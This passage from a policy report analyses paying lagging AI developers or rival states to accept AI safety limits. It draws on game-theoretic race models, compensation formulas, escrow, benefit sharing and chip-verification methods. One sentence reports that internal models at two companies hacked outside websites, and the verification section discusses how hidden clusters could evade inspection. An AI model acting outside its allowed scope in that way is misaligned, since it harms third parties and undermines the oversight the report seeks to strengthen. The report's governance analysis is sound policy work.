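Shared technology avoids the problem because it keeps the gap between leader and laggard constant. The laggard's threat to rejoin the race is as strong in the twentieth period as in the first, so the leader still has as much reason to keep sharing. But Stafford and Trager also found cases in which both cash and shared technology work, and some in which only cash does.

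### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, the discount factor is 0.95, so a benefit one period from now is worth 95 per cent as much as the same benefit today. A state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each period, and one in ten discoveries at the frontier is transformative AI. A leader researching alone would therefore need 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI.

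Research costs 1 per period, and each discovery earns 0.9 per period in total. Each state loses an average of 0.25 per period to accidents for every state doing research. After the race, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

Stafford and Trager report what each state would choose at each gap. The values below follow from the rules of their model and show what each choice is worth over the whole future, excluding income from what the states already know. The laggard chooses at the start of a period, and the leader chooses just after making a discovery.

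| Gap | Laggard holds back | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | Laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | Leader withholds |

At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give it up. At a gap of two, its prospects in a race are poor enough that it prefers the free technology. The leader shares its discoveries at a gap of two but withholds them at three or more. Withholding a discovery lets it keep income worth 8.6 that it would otherwise have given away, but starts a race. The race would cost it 9.4 at a gap of two but only 8.1 at a gap of three, because the laggard is less likely to catch up.

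At a gap of two, the leader gains less than 2 per cent by sharing, so a slightly different estimate of the laggard's strength could change the leader's decision.

Lowering the penalty for losing the race makes this deal impossible. If the penalty were 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap. But the leader, with less to fear from losing, would withhold its discoveries at every gap, and the two would race.

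Cash would work better than technology in this example. The laggard's research earns enough to be worth doing even with no hope of the prize, so the leader is never safe from competition and always has a reason to pay. By the same arithmetic, both sides would keep to a deal in which the leader paid 3.2 at the end of each period, as long as the gap was at least two. Small, frequent payments leave the leader less to gain from breaking the deal, because skipping one saves it only 3.2, while withholding a discovery saves it 8.6.

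### When a large lead is enough

In the model, whether a leader can avoid a race by getting far enough ahead depends on how much ordinary discoveries earn. The ranges below are for a very large gap, with the example's other values unchanged.

| Income per discovery | What happens when the laggard is very far behind |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 0.33 | The laggard stops researching without being paid |
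| About 0.33 to 0.50 | The laggard would race, but the leader shares technology to avoid the extra accidents |
| Above about 0.50 | The leader keeps its discoveries and both race |

A large lead is therefore enough when ordinary discoveries earn little or accidents are costly. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

The example's income of 0.9 is in the highest range, where a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. The paper calls this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when discoveries come often, each one is unlikely to be transformative AI, and the prize matters a lot. If income from ordinary discoveries is too high, no gap will work. Very profitable AI products would therefore make this kind of deal harder, because the leader would give up more with each discovery it shared.

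### What the model leaves out

The biggest difference from a safety limit is that only the laggard holds back. The leader continues alone towards transformative AI and still causes accidents. A safety limit would restrain both, which weakens the argument against cash. If the leader has paused too, its lead does not grow, and the laggard can still threaten to resume the race. Regular payments might then last as long as the pause.

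Whether the laggard needs paying also depends on what each side fears. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause without payment. If neither does, both race, and paying the laggard would not stop the leader. At intermediate levels of fear, each may be willing to pause if the other does, so they need reassurance more than money. A side payment fits best in the case the paper calls "Subversion", where the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it.

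The model also has only two players. If there were a second laggard, buying out the first would improve the second's chance of winning, so the second would demand a higher price. With several leaders, each might wait for the others to pay, as countries do when they all benefit from a restraint.

In the basic model, both states know the size of the gap between them. Stafford and Trager also tested versions in which some information is hidden. In one, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. Some deals then fail, but others survive, particularly when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious damage. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over discoveries on a fixed schedule. This can work too, although an unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share and appear to be cheating.

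In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. Making capabilities public reduces the danger overall, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory.

The model also assumes that the leader has something safe to share, because technology the leader has already tested causes no accidents in the laggard's hands. Civilian nuclear help was less safe, if Fuhrmann is right that it made weapons programmes more likely. A general-purpose technology is especially hard to share safely, because the recipient can use it for military ends as well as to produce goods. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models two countries that divide their resources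 between arms and production, and finds that a leader might refuse to transfer such a technology.

Even safety technology can have mixed effects. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a capable and very hostile one may cut corners while still behind. If the leader makes the technology safer, states may use it sooner, which would cancel some of the benefit.

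The game ends when one state reaches transformative AI, so even the laggard's best deal means certain defeat. A promise to share the winnings could make defeat more acceptable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that both sides might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. They would need a binding agreement before the race was decided, because the winner would have no reason to share afterwards. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players of simulated AI races met the same problem, and raises the question of what could stop the first state to succeed from breaking its promise.

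### Money held by a third party

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a promise that a party either cannot break or would lose something by breaking. One way to create such a loss is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner behaves as agreed. A leader could deposit several years of payments in advance, so that the laggard would not depend on the leader's goodwill. Either side could also deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke the limit.

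Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how large a deposit would have to be. In his model, two developers each decide whether to release a very powerful AI first. A disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. If each expects the other to release at once with the same risk, waiting gives no protection, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision. In the Stafford and Trager model, by contrast, a laggard that holds back does reduce the number of accidents.

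Suppose release costs 10, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each developer 100. If the winner takes everything, Tan's formula predicts that the developers will release the AI as soon as a safe one would be worth 12.5. They should wait until it would be worth 62.5 if the harm to both is counted. A developer would wait that long only if it risked losing a deposit of 200, twice its own loss from a disaster. It would forfeit the deposit if it released the AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

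No developer could afford a deposit large enough for a disaster that threatened civilisation. Tan argues that a smaller deposit would still delay release and could be large enough for disasters that society would survive. But a developer that expects to dominate its rivals may be willing to lose the deposit.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable, identifies further problems with escrow. If the money is returned on a fixed date, it gives the owner no reason to keep the promise after that. Governments may also be unwilling to deposit enough to matter compared with the wealth and power that advanced AI could bring. And a state that wins the race might be strong enough to take its deposit back by force.

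The United States could instead place computer chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States could keep using the chips for permitted work, so they could stay there indefinitely. But the host country would have to act before the United States became too powerful to defy.

### Ownership stakes

The leader could also give the laggard a share of its eventual success, much as the fur seal treaty shared out the skins. A laggard that owned part of the leading project would lose less if that project won.

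In Tan's model, with the numbers above, the developers would wait long enough without any deposit if the loser received 40 per cent of the prize. The required share approaches half as the possible disaster gets worse. Few leaders would accept such a split if they expected to win easily.

Sharing the prize could also undermine a deal to share technology. In the Stafford and Trager example, the leader stopped cooperating when losing became less bad for it. A leader that would receive a large share of the prize even if it lost would have less reason to share technology with the laggard during the race. Stakes in the prize might therefore work better as a replacement for technology sharing than as an addition to it.

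Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its model for a joint AI project on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to own a global satellite network. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would rely on companies whose shares investors around the world could buy. Shares give the laggard a claim from the beginning, but not control of the computers. The host country could still cancel foreign shares or refuse to pay dividends, so the laggard would need protection that lasted after the project succeeded.

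### Staged and reversible steps

If neither side can trust the other to keep a large promise, they can exchange small ones, as Ukraine and Russia did, so that neither gains much by walking away. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to AI agreements by looking for those that would least increase the first defector's chance of winning. It calculates that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep two rival blocs in an agreement. The calculation assumes that winning is worth only about one and a half times as much as the present balance of power, and that defecting first gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning.

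It is safer to start with steps that a party can reverse. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can slow down or speed up at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The leader may then slow to the pace of safety research and let its rival catch up, in effect giving up its lead instead of money. Both firms then continue at that pace.

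In one example, safety research advances half as fast as a firm racing at full speed, and both racing and restraint are stable. A leader that slows down while its rival never stops racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The leader therefore slows down only if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up. The threat of a permanent race can make that expectation reasonable.

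The threat is weaker if firms can hide their best models. At moderate levels of risk, restraint survives only if each firm finds out soon enough that the other has sped up. A long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival can react. Restraint can survive any delay if the risk is high enough, but it fails even with a short delay if the risk is very low.

Permanent steps require more trust than reversible ones. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. If detection is faster, each would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If each thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. A laggard might therefore accept a reversible pause when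 it would refuse to dismantle its computers, though the payer would get less security for its money.

### Rewards and penalties for developers

The payments discussed so far go to a particular laggard. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers that reward or punish one another for their safety records. In this evolutionary model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing best rather than plan ahead. Safe development is slower and costs more, but a developer that cuts corners may suffer a disaster that wipes out its own gains.

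The table shows the outcome without rewards or penalties if cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast.

| Risk of disaster from cutting corners | Better for developers as a group | What most developers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cut corners |
| 33% to 78% | Be safe | Cut corners |
| Above 78% | Be safe | Be safe |

Incentives are useful only in the middle range of risk. A reward speeds up another safe developer and slows the giver, as when a company lends staff or shares knowledge. Suppose a safe developer moves at a speed of 1, and a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed but takes 1.5 from the giver's. A developer that gives rewards then has the advantage over one that cuts corners at any risk above 44 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without rewards. Rewards lower this threshold only if they add more speed than they take away.

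But rewards have a free-rider problem. A safe developer does best by accepting rewards and giving none, so developers that give them remain rare. Those few can still help safe behaviour spread before others stop copying them. An outside fund would avoid this problem because it would not be racing, and giving rewards would not slow it down.

Penalties work in more cases than rewards, and can reduce unsafe development even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. But when the risk is low, strong penalties can suppress fast development that would have benefited everyone, and rewards do not have this drawback. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the size of the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

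Real players may not behave like imitators. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared how people and language models played a related race for a prize, in versions with two companies and with more than two. The models adopted more extreme strategies than the people.

The case for rewards also depends on Han and colleagues' assumption that only developers that cut corners risk disaster, and that safe development carries no danger however fast it goes. If a disaster would hurt everyone, being safe gives a developer less protection, so it would need a larger incentive to stay safe. Speed may also be dangerous in itself. In the example, the reward quadruples the recipient's speed, making it much faster than a developer that cuts corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of reversible steps, the same boost could push AI capabilities past what safety research can handle. A reward of computing power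 or technical help could then speed up the race, unless the recipient could use it only for safety work or had to keep to a limit on capabilities.

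## What would a fund for AI safety limits pay for, and how much would it cost?

A fund for AI safety limits could pay for testing, security and inspections, much as the Multilateral Fund pays for converting factories. For a country with no frontier developer, that might cost tens of millions of dollars. A lagging company would also want to recover the profit it lost by waiting. A rival power such as China would want compensation for a smaller chance of winning the AI race. Compensating that rival could cost trillions of dollars if it stopped alone, but it might need no payment if the leader stopped too.

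### What each recipient would give up

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a safety limit would stop little of what they do now. They would mainly give up the chance to host developers who leave other countries to avoid the limit. Countries outside the ozone treaty could have taken over CFC production in a similar way.

Joining would also take some work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. Members would have to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so even a country with one modest data centre would need officials who could find and register its chips.

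These countries want more than cheap technology in return. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that poorer countries want control over the AI they use, and that help from the United States or China may make them more dependent. The paper suggests that India could bargain for better terms because it is the largest open market for the big technology companies.

A lagging company that accepted limits would give up sales and perhaps its hope of catching up. Because it answers to investors, it might accept enough money in return, or computing power, technical help or shares in the leading company. Competition law could prevent a leading company from paying a rival to delay a product, in which case a government or an independent fund would have to pay.

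A rival power that accepted limits would risk its military and economic security as well as income, so it might care most about things that money cannot buy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, criticises export controls as a zero-sum approach that leaves less room for cooperation. It proposes a system centred on the United Nations instead. The report is not official Chinese policy, but many of its contributors work for Chinese institutes and companies. It suggests that China might value access to chips and an equal say in the rules more than cash.

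### The lowest acceptable payment

The Multilateral Fund works out a grant from a factory's extra costs and savings. A developer that accepts a safety limit also loses time and may lose the race, so the calculation needs more terms:

*P* = *C* + *D* + *pV* − *rL*

*P* is the lowest payment the recipient would accept. *C* is the cost of testing, security, monitoring and safeguards, and *D* is the income lost through delay, minus any savings. *C* and *D* together roughly make up the alignment tax.

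The term *p* is how much the limit lowers the recipient's chance of being first to reach decisive capability, meaning AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate its rivals. *V* is how much more winning that race is worth to the recipient than losing it. The term *r* is how much the limit lowers the risk of a disaster, and *L* is the recipient's loss from a disaster.

The table applies the formula to invented figures.

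| | State with no frontier developer | Lagging company | Rival power stops alone | Rival power and leader both stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance, *C* | $20 million | $0.4 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Income lost through delay, *D* | $5 million | $3 billion | $195 billion | $195 billion |
| Lower chance of winning, *pV* | $1 million | $2 billion | $4,000 billion | $200 billion |
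| Less the benefit of lower risk, *rL* | −$6 million | −$0.4 billion | −$200 billion | −$500 billion |
| **Lowest acceptable payment, *P*** | **$20 million** | **$5 billion** | **$4,000 billion** | **None** |

The state spends $4 million a year for five years, or $20 million in total, on a small office and its inspectors. It had a 0.01 per cent chance of hosting the winner, which would have been worth $10 billion to it, so its expected loss is $1 million. Compliance is therefore by far its largest cost, as it was for small countries under the ozone treaty. A state with large data centres would have more income to lose and would ask for more money.

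The company delays its next model by six months. Its largest cost is $3 billion in lost profit. The example also assumes that the delay lowers its chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by 0.2 percentage points, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. If the chance fell by more than 0.3 points, this expected loss would become the largest cost.

For the rival power, winning is worth $20 trillion more than losing, and a disaster would cost it the same amount. If it stops while the leader continues, its chance of winning falls from 25 to 5 per cent, a loss far larger than any other term in the calculation. If both stop, its chance of winning falls by only one point, and the risk of disaster falls by 2.5 points, compared with one point if the rival stops alone. The rival then gains $100 billion from the limit even without being paid.

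A shared limit could even help a laggard by letting it catch up while the leader waited. The leader, rather than the laggard, might then want compensation. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), what states would gain or lose by joining may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next country.

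The price also depends on what the recipient believes. If the rival thought there was no risk of disaster, it would want $400 billion to stop, even if the leader stopped too. In this example, convincing it of the danger would save the payers that whole sum. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that the signatories would already see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. Such countries would need to be paid much less.

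A fund could check compliance costs and estimate lost income from past sales, but it could not audit a lost chance of winning. Paying for that chance would also reward whoever raced hardest before the deal. An early cut-off date, like the ones the Multilateral Fund uses for new factories, would reduce this incentive, but a rival that had grown stronger since that date could refuse the offer.

### How this compares with the ozone fund

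If 150 countries each needed $20 million to comply with an AI limit, the total would be $3 billion, or about two-thirds of the $4.49 billion that the Multilateral Fund had approved by 2025. Paying just the lagging company in the example would cost more than the Multilateral Fund has ever approved. Paying the rival to stop alone would cost almost 900 times as much.

The AI industry's spending is on a similar scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Not all of it is for AI, but at that rate the four companies would spend the Multilateral Fund's lifetime total in a little over two days.

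Company values show how much shareholders might lose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A safety limit that reduced its value by 1 per cent would cost its shareholders $17.5 billion, almost four times what the ozone fund has approved.

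But the payers could draw on the same wealth. A 1 per cent levy on the four companies' capital spending would raise $7.4 billion a year. One year's revenue would almost cover the costs for both the 150 countries and the lagging company, but raising $4 trillion would take more than 500 years. A fund financed by the industry could therefore afford compliance costs and some lost profits, but it could not pay a rival power enough to leave the AI race.

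### What the payers could share

In a study for GovAI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) examined ways to give other countries access to AI's gains, which they call benefit sharing. The payers could share the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns, and could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. Dennis and colleagues see encouraging countries to join such an agreement as one of several reasons to share, along with reducing poverty and helping countries develop their own technology.

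Computing power is the most useful resource to offer. Recipients can use it to build new models, adapt existing ones or run applications, and a cloud provider can increase the supply or cut it off. But computing power is much less useful to a country without skilled engineers and good infrastructure. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. Leading states may also withdraw the offer when recipients want it most, because they will be least willing to share AI when it matters most to their own power.

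Access to finished systems saves a country the cost of building its own, and the provider can monitor how people use them. However, access is a weak incentive if countries can get it without joining, as with early offers of civilian nuclear technology. In January 2025 the leading chatbots were already available in most countries, and the cost of using them was falling quickly.

Money is the most flexible of the three because a recipient can spend it on whatever it needs. A recipient may therefore prefer cash to goods that cost the payer the same. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. The clause would be a poor way to buy restraint, because a laggard would have to hold back long before the money arrived.

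Another proposal is a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends around the world. Its value would rise with the industry's, so the payments would be less likely to fall behind what recipients were giving up. But governments might be unwilling to send the money abroad. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

Conditions make the payments useful to a funder who wants restraint but less attractive to many recipients. Dennis and colleagues warn that a ban on developing competing models could undermine a country's ability to build its own technology. A safety limit might amount to such a ban for a lagging developer.

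### Sharing benefits or sharing power

The leader can share benefits, such as money, new medicines or monitored access to an older model, and leave the balance of power between itself and the recipient roughly as it was. If it handed over its best model, offensive military technology or a veto over what it builds next, it would be sharing power and would change that balance. The difference is one of degree, since a very large payment that the leader can't take back also makes the recipient more powerful.

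Benefits might be enough to persuade a small state or a company to accept limits. A rival state that gave up its own AI programme would probably want a share of power too, because a leader that got far enough ahead could cut off the money or the access without fear of the consequences. A rival with its own copy of the leading model would depend less on the leader's goodwill.

The leader could promise a rival a share of the prize instead of paying it cash up front. In the example, a rival that stopped alone would need $4 trillion in cash, but it would also accept a promise of about 21 per cent of the leader's winnings, if it trusted the promise. The expected cost to the leader would be the same, but the leader would not have to raise the money beforehand. This assumes that the winner could divide the prize, which is easier for profits than for military superiority.

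### Inducements in the treaty proposals

Treaty proposals cover limits and inspections in much more detail than payments. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant countries with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then turning to economic sanctions if these are not enough. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence, so a country that stayed out would lose access to important technology. The ozone treaty's trade bans put similar pressure on non-members.

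They offer China a share of power. China and the United States would be founding members of the council that governed the treaty, and each could make its own checks on the other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it would probably take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. The two governments would therefore have good reason to spend money on countries that are still well behind.

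Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found three main inducements: a joint AI laboratory, sharing of AI resources and technology, and restrictions on trade in AI products with countries that did not meet the treaty's standards. They consider benefit sharing and trade restrictions the most promising, which is close to the combination the ozone treaty used. But the provisions they recommend for their own treaty concentrate on computing thresholds, audits and checks on the supply of chips, and include neither benefit sharing nor trade restrictions.

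A joint laboratory could do more for a laggard than a grant because it would give the laggard a part in the winning project. But it would also give rivals access to the leader's knowledge, so the leader would have to value their restraint very highly to agree to it.

Governments are a long way from agreeing to any of these bargains. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. At the Security Council that September, the White House science adviser said that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". A fund with its own committee and inspectors would probably face the same objection.

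### Paying in computing power

Computing power may be worth more to a recipient than it costs the giver. American export controls restrict China's purchases of the most advanced chips, so China might accept a supply of chips in place of a much larger sum of money.

This would shrink the leader's lead. Suppose the leader gave the rival in the example $10 billion worth of chips, which raised the rival's chance of winning by one percentage point once the limit ended. The rival would gain another $200 billion in expected value, and the leader could lose a similar amount. Dennis and colleagues warn that shared technology might even lead a laggard to join a race it would otherwise have avoided, by improving its chance of winning.

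The leader could reduce this danger by offering time on computers it controls instead of the chips themselves. Cloud providers could check what kind of work their customers do and refuse to train risky models. The leader could also share models that are older or designed for a single purpose. In a summary of the GovAI study, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest that defensive uses, such as protecting computer networks, probably carry less risk. Defensive uses would also benefit the leader, since cyberattacks and epidemics cross borders.

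Even running an existing model could strengthen a rival's programme if the model can do AI research. Scher and colleagues argue that once models can automate much of that work, governments will have to control their use as well as their training. An offer of computing power "for permitted uses" would then have to permit far fewer uses.

Payments that the leader can withdraw are the safest for the leader, but they also leave the recipient most dependent on it. A government that wants technological independence may prefer a smaller payment that it can keep. Cash avoids some of the security problems, but a recipient that is free to buy chips can spend the cash on computing power.

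### The UN's fund for AI capacity

The United Nations has plans for a global AI fund, but its purpose is to help poorer countries use and develop AI. An advisory body proposed the fund in 2024. Governments then asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Voluntary contributions would make the fund more like the Green Climate Fund than the Multilateral Fund.

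The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (Guterres, 2025) divides countries into five levels of AI development and suggests matching the type of finance to the level. Countries at the lowest level need basic computing power, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models. Many also lack the means to plan for AI, since 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

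Guterres announced in a later United Nations speech that consultations on the fund would begin soon. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, UN Geneva (2026) reported. No pledges seem to have followed. A summit on AI safety in Barbados that November was still urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

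In his United Nations speech in New Delhi, Guterres said the money would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", none of which requires a country to accept a safety limit. In the wider plans, safety standards are something countries need help to develop, not a condition of getting help. Participants in Barbados called for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and for shared regional pools of AI chips, but as separate proposals.

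The two could be combined. The operator of a regional pool could refuse to train models above an agreed limit and require a country to register its other large chip clusters before using the pool. The Multilateral Fund similarly made some grants conditional on import controls. Without such a condition, a capacity fund could eventually help create new frontier developers, since the UN's path to the highest level includes learning to train large models. That is unlikely to happen soon with $3 billion spread over many countries.

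Recipients might object that such a condition would keep them behind, as countries without nuclear weapons objected to the NPT. They also have little frontier development to restrain, so the condition would do more to prevent future havens than to slow the present race.

The fund will soon lose its main advocate, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Governments are also divided over the UN's role. In late November, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States and the European Union objected to the text. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding even to take part properly in the next round of UN talks on AI.

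## Would lagging AI developers or states keep limits they were paid to accept?

A laggard paid to accept an AI safety limit would probably keep it as long as others could see what its computers were doing and could still withhold something it needed. Neither condition is assured in late 2026. Inspectors could count large groups of AI chips, but they have no proven way to rule out hidden ones. American competition law makes it risky for one AI company to pay another to wait. The United States and China have started to discuss AI safety, but Washington is restricting the chips that might be its most attractive offer.

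### Developers that say they would slow down

Some leading developers already say they would slow down if their rivals did. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier AI together. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, wanted companies to be able to check that rivals had stopped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they warned that a slowdown without such checks could let the "least cautious" developers catch up.

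In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that month that their internal models hacked outside websites. They paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and largely resumed training, but neither adopted a formal pause.

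In these statements, the companies ask for assurance about rivals rather than money. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise to pause on its own, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Companies that think this way have a reason to keep a shared limit once everyone has joined. But most of the support comes from leading companies, so it is weaker evidence of what a laggard would do.

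A fund would also have few developers to watch, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips. Few companies make these chips, so Scher and colleagues think a treaty could track new ones from the point of production.

### Counting chips instead of chemicals

Governments could count chips from production and trade records, much as the ozone treaty counts chemicals, but the count would not show how the chips were being used. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requiring approval for runs above 10²². Inspectors would have to keep checking, because a cluster that serves customers could switch to a forbidden run within a day, faster than a converted refrigerator factory could go back to using ozone-depleting chemicals.

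| What inspectors need to know | Possible method | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where declared chips are | Time the chips' replies to trusted servers | Misses chips that nobody declared |
| Who rents computing power | Audit cloud providers | Providers must open customer records |
| Whether a cluster is training a model | Analyse its power use and workload data | Other heavy computing can use power in the same way |
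| Whether hidden clusters exist | Combine sales records, power data, intelligence and whistleblowers | Many chips were sold before any tracking began |
| Whether researchers are working on forbidden methods | Interview staff and review code | Research needs fewer chips and leaves less evidence |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using such checks to enforce export controls first, which would test them before an AI agreement depended on them.

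Checking a cluster's work is harder if its owner wants to deceive the inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers software that recognises training runs to be ready for use where the operator cooperates, but not yet where the operator resists. It also finds no published study of how often detection based on power use raises false alarms. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. The proposal does not address undeclared computing power.

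Hidden clusters are the closest equivalent to the secret factories behind the rise in CFC-11. Those factories released a gas that distant stations could measure, but a secret training run only gives off heat and draws power, as any data centre does. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements through chips, covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial objections. It also leaves out the consumer graphics chips that someone determined to cheat might use.

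A limit on research would be harder still to verify. Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft treaty, lists 28 possible methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. He notes that some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable.

Companies also use their own models to speed up research before releasing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this practice in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Anthropic had agreed to the assessment, but a laggard would be much less willing to show the same material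 to inspectors from a rival state, who might use it to improve their own country's models.

The two governments could practise verification before they agree on any limit. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A similar trial at one data centre in each country could settle which measurements both sides trust, though it would reveal little about hidden clusters.

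### Would the money attract new racers?

A fund that bought out lagging developers could encourage others to become laggards, much as the HFC-23 credits encouraged factories to make more waste. The risk is small for grants that cover only the cost of complying, because nobody would build a frontier laboratory to get $20 million for inspectors. The risk is much larger if the fund replaces lost profits.

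Suppose the fund offers $5 billion to any company within six months of the leader. If a newcomer could get that close for $3 billion, it could make $2 billion by entering the race and then taking the payment to drop out. An existing laggard could also qualify by renting more chips before the negotiations.

An AI fund could set a cut-off date, as the ozone fund did. It could choose a date that had already passed and pay only for clusters that sales or rental records showed were running by then. It could also copy that fund's rule that each payment reduces the total a country may claim. Otherwise, a company could take the money, close, and reopen under another name with the same staff.

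A cut-off date removes the incentive to enter for the payment, but some newcomers would enter anyway because they wanted to win. Like the plants shut out of the HFC-23 scheme, they would have no payment to lose, so their governments would have to make them obey the limit.

Software makes buyouts harder to verify. Inspectors could watch workers dismantle a CFC plant, but a developer that deletes a model may have kept a copy. A fund would be safer paying in instalments for work that inspectors can keep checking than paying once for deletion.

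Openly released models are harder to control because anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Each such release makes it cheaper to become a laggard, so more people might demand payment. A company could also threaten to release its next model openly unless it is paid to keep the model private.

A fund could treat the open release of a model above the safety limit as a breach by the developer's home country, rather than pay to keep particular models private. A release would then put the government's whole payment at risk rather than one company's. The rule could not be enforced against someone who adapted an older model on a few chips, because the draft treaty leaves small clusters unmonitored.

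### What drug makers' payments show about the law

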